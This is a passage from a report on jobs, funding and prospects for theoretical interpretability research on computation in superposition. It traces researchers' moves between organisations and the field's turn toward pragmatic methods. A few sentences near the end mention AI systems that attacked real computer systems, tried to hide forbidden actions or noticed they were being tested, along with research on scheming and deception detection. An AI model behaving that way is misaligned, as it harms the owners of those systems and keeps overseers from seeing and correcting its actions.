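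| Author | Earlier position | Position in 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel | Apollo Research | Coefficient Giving | Grantmaking |
| Bushnaq | Apollo Research | Goodfire | Parameter decomposition, with some theory |
| Heimersheim | Apollo Research, then FAR.AI | Google DeepMind | Technical staff, subject unknown |
| Linsefors | Grant-funded research | Independent, with a grant | This theory |

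Four people are too few to give a success rate, and they may not be typical, because someone with a job at a well-known organisation is easier to trace than someone who has left research. But the other ten may include people with secure jobs. Adler and Shavit had positions at MIT and Red Hat when they released their lower bounds.

Mendel joined the funder in November 2024, a month after publishing *Circuits in Superposition* with Bushnaq. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) recalls spending most of his time before joining on "wacky theory math ideas". He enjoys the new job more than he expected, but doesn't plan to put his name on any papers in the foreseeable future.

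Heimersheim has a doctorate in astronomy. FAR.AI's profile *Stefan Heimersheim* lists six publications. Only one, the paper by Bhagat and colleagues, is about computation in superposition. The others cover subjects such as detecting deception and tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. He left FAR.AI in February 2026, and his two papers with Ferreira da Silva appeared that July, so he has kept working on the theory alongside other work.

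Bushnaq's posts are similarly mixed. Of four posts between May and August 2026 on the author page *Lucius Bushnaq*, two are about parameter decomposition, one is the memorisation challenge, and one is about why alignment doesn't generalise well.

### What happened at Apollo Research

Apollo Research supported much of the early theory, but mainly as a by-product of other work. According to its *18-month update* (2024), *Circuits in Superposition* grew out of discussions about the assumptions behind a new method for splitting up a network's weights.

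At that time, Apollo wanted to become the main centre for interpretability methods outside the AI companies and was looking for a large funder to support this. It had enough money for about nine months. Fundraising was cutting into its leaders' technical work, and they wanted to bring salaries closer to competitive levels.

The team soon broke up. At least six Apollo researchers, including Bushnaq and Heimersheim, contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (January 2025). By June, Sharkey, who had co-founded Apollo, was at Goodfire, as were Bushnaq and Braun. Chughtai later co-signed a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. It is unclear whether a lack of money caused the departures or Goodfire made better offers.

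Goodfire took on the main line of research. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presents a method developed mostly at Apollo. The method splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces and trains small networks to predict which pieces are needed for a given input. It then shrinks the other pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method could in principle find computation in superposition. The theory helps with such design choices, but most of the work is devising training objectives and running experiments.

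In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and had raised money from investors to build safety products. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* describes teams working on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals), monitoring and governance, but no interpretability team.

Goodfire has far more money than Apollo had in 2024. *Our Series B* announced a $150 million investment that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. In November 2026, *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, in The Information, reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company. A purchase could give Goodfire's researchers more job security, but it could also change what they work on.

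### Are there openings for this work?

None of the recent job openings described below mentions computation in superposition. The sample is small and mostly from AI safety organisations, so other openings may mention it.

The closest matches are temporary programmes for people with a background in mathematics or physics. Principles of Intelligence, in *Connecting scientists*, offers three:

- A six-week residency in applied mathematics in London, for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics, computer science or related fields.
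- A three-month summer fellowship, which pairs about 20 people from the sciences of complex systems with AI safety mentors.
- An affiliateship of 6 to 12 months for established researchers.

A strong record in theory could be enough for the residency, and perhaps for the affiliateship.

Goodfire ran a full-time fellowship in San Francisco in autumn 2025. It matched each fellow with a senior researcher and required a tangible result within three months, such as a co-authored paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure. One suggested topic was how networks represent what they memorise and what they generalise, which is close to the later memorisation challenge. A theorist could have contributed to a paper there, but would have had to join an existing line of research and finish in about half the time Linsefors and Bushnaq needed to test their construction in code.

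Permanent jobs usually require other skills. Apollo's openings in May 2026 were for research on scheming, evaluations and monitoring. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute had eight openings, none of them in an interpretability team. They included jobs in software engineering, the risks of AI agents, and red-teaming (testing systems by attacking them). A researcher who had proved results about the capacity of neural networks but had no practical experience of training or testing models would be poorly prepared for most of these jobs.

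Grantmaking is an exception, because it needs people who understand research but don't have to do it. Coefficient Giving wanted to hire three or four technical grantmakers in late 2025 and wasn't sure it would find enough good candidates. Mendel explains that the team looks for people who could succeed in research, most of whom don't want to leave it. When he received his own offer, he was the only candidate still under consideration.

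A few people already have jobs close to the theory. Ari Brill, a former astrophysicist who is now a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, describes building mathematical and empirical models of how AI systems develop internal representations (*Ari Brill*). Claudio Mayrink Verdun, a mathematician at MIT with a doctorate from Munich, works on the foundations of trustworthy AI. Interpretability is only one topic in that job, which also covers fairness, safeguards for AI agents and economic effects (MIT FutureTech, *Claudio Mayrink Verdun*). A doctoral student would probably also have to make the theory part of a broader project.

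AI companies hire pure mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, decided in 2026 to join OpenAI. BetaKit reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and a machine learning lab the best place for him to work on it (*U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize, to join OpenAI*). His case is weak evidence about a recent graduate's chances of being hired.

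### Four routes compared

The table compares four ways to pay for several years of this work. A dash means unknown.

| Route | Length of contract | Published pay | Freedom to choose problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, then a grant | Six weeks to a year, then typically up to two years | $6,000 to $10,000 a month for an affiliateship | A mentor's topics at first, then whatever the grant covers |
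| Research engineer who does some theory | Usually open-ended | — | Limited by the employer's plans |
| Academic mathematician or computer scientist | A few years for a postdoc, permanent for some professors | — | Wide, especially with a permanent post |
| Independent researcher | As long as the grant or savings last | — | Widest, if no funder has to agree |

The affiliateship would pay $72,000 to $120,000 for a full year. The London residency pays $6,000 to $15,000 in total, or about $4,300 to $10,900 a month. These rates are enough to live on in many places, but someone relying only on affiliateships would need five to ten of them to cover five years.

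A short fellowship can lead to a longer job. Asvin G finished a doctorate in 2023 and worked in number theory and algebraic geometry, then spent about five months as an Anthropic Fellow studying language models. According to Foresight Institute's *Asvin G*, he now develops mathematical frameworks at Simplex for a science that connects AI with cognition, philosophy and biology. Many mathematicians interested in the theory would probably like this kind of career, though his subject is broader.

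A company job usually has no end date, but its security depends on the company's money and plans. Apollo aimed to keep at least six months of spending in reserve. Its interpretability researchers left within about a year of publishing *Circuits in Superposition*. They could move because other employers wanted people who develop interpretability methods. Researchers with only theoretical results might have had fewer options.

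A permanent academic post can take many years to reach. Vaintrob, for example, received a doctorate from MIT in 2016 and later spent time at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, according to the Institute's page *Dmitry Vaintrob*. Vaintrob was still a postdoc in January 2024.

Independent researchers can pursue a problem in any direction, which suited the slow repair of the 2024 calculation. But they have to find the next grant themselves, and the funder's priorities may change in the meantime.

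### Is the theory a good way into research?

Starting work on the theory costs little, and its main results, open problems and discussions are public. Experts can also easily judge a construction or a corrected proof, which helps people without a well-known university or employer.

The best example is Linsefors, whose work on the theory led in about a year to a place on a large company project, but not to a job at the company. After the repair of the 2024 calculation was published in June 2025, Goodfire helped to support Linsefors's next paper with Bushnaq. Linsefors then co-wrote *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026), which applied parameter decomposition to a language model. The other co-authors included four Goodfire researchers and three people from the MATS fellowship programme.

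Michael Ivanitskiy, one of the MATS researchers, is probably also the lead author of the 2026 paper on typical and worst-case sets of active features. If so, at least one person has both worked on the theory and held a fellowship in a closely related subject. Sharkey, now a principal investigator at Goodfire, mentors at MATS, so a fellow can work directly with a possible employer.

However, it is hard to tell how much the theory itself helped anyone get hired. Mendel and Bushnaq already worked at Apollo when they wrote *Circuits in Superposition*, and Heimersheim had also published on deception detectors and several other subjects, so employers could have wanted them for reasons other than the theory. It is also unclear whether the theory helped Newgas or Heimersheim's three co-authors on the 2025 paper, whose careers would be better evidence of its value to newcomers.

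A clever construction may also impress employers less than it did in 2024, because AI agents can now produce one within days. Finding a flaw in a well-known experiment, as Bhagat and colleagues did, is probably better evidence of a researcher's judgement.

Training programmes may not reward such judgement enough. A commenter on Manifund, a project-funding website, complains that nearly all programmes for new alignment researchers produce "coding minions for ML labs" and weak conference papers, with little emphasis on original thinking. The commenter names PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, as the main exception. This is one person's opinion, but the requirements above also suggest that a newcomer who only proves theorems has few programmes to choose from.

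### Is it a good subject to stay in?

The theory depends on very few funders. Coefficient Giving has funded Linsefors's work and, under its old name, was one of four funders of Principles of Intelligence. Someone who moves from a grant to an affiliateship there may therefore still rely on the same funder.

Coefficient Giving's support for theory may depend on one or two people. In a comment on Mendel's post, a colleague writes that without him, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for theory and interpretability, because the colleague doesn't know these areas nearly as well. Mendel used to work on technical AI safety in general, but his staff page, *Jake Mendel*, now lists him under special projects for "short timelines", the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Someone else may now judge proposals about the theory.

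But the funder has much more money to give. Its technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to exceed $140 million in 2025, with only three people to investigate proposals. The same colleague thinks that Mendel did far more for theory and interpretability by funding dozens of projects than he could have through his own research. The colleague was helping to recruit grantmakers, and so had a reason to make the job sound important. Still, if the colleague is right, a theorist who leaves the field can help it grow, provided some of the money reaches other theorists.

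Employers' priorities are a bigger problem. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for safety and measures progress by experiments on related tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced the change, urged more researchers in companies and universities to do the same.

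Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported this with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there wanted to study a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, and adding a direction to its activations worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

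Anthropic has since made a similar change. Lindsey explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that the team has had to investigate cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. This leaves less room for a theory that may take years to become useful, especially since its central assumption about neurons now looks doubtful for real language models.

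*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to Google DeepMind's new approach, argues that this way of judging research favours the wrong projects. According to the essay, interpretability methods need extra resources but must compete with simpler methods that only look at a model's inputs and outputs. Projects survive if they score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This is a reasonable argument for funding some theory, but it gives employers no particular reason to choose computation in superposition over another theory.

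Goodfire's growth shows that investors will pay for attempts to understand networks in detail. But in the talks with OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If Cammarata is right about neurons, the theory of computation in superposition has much less to explain.
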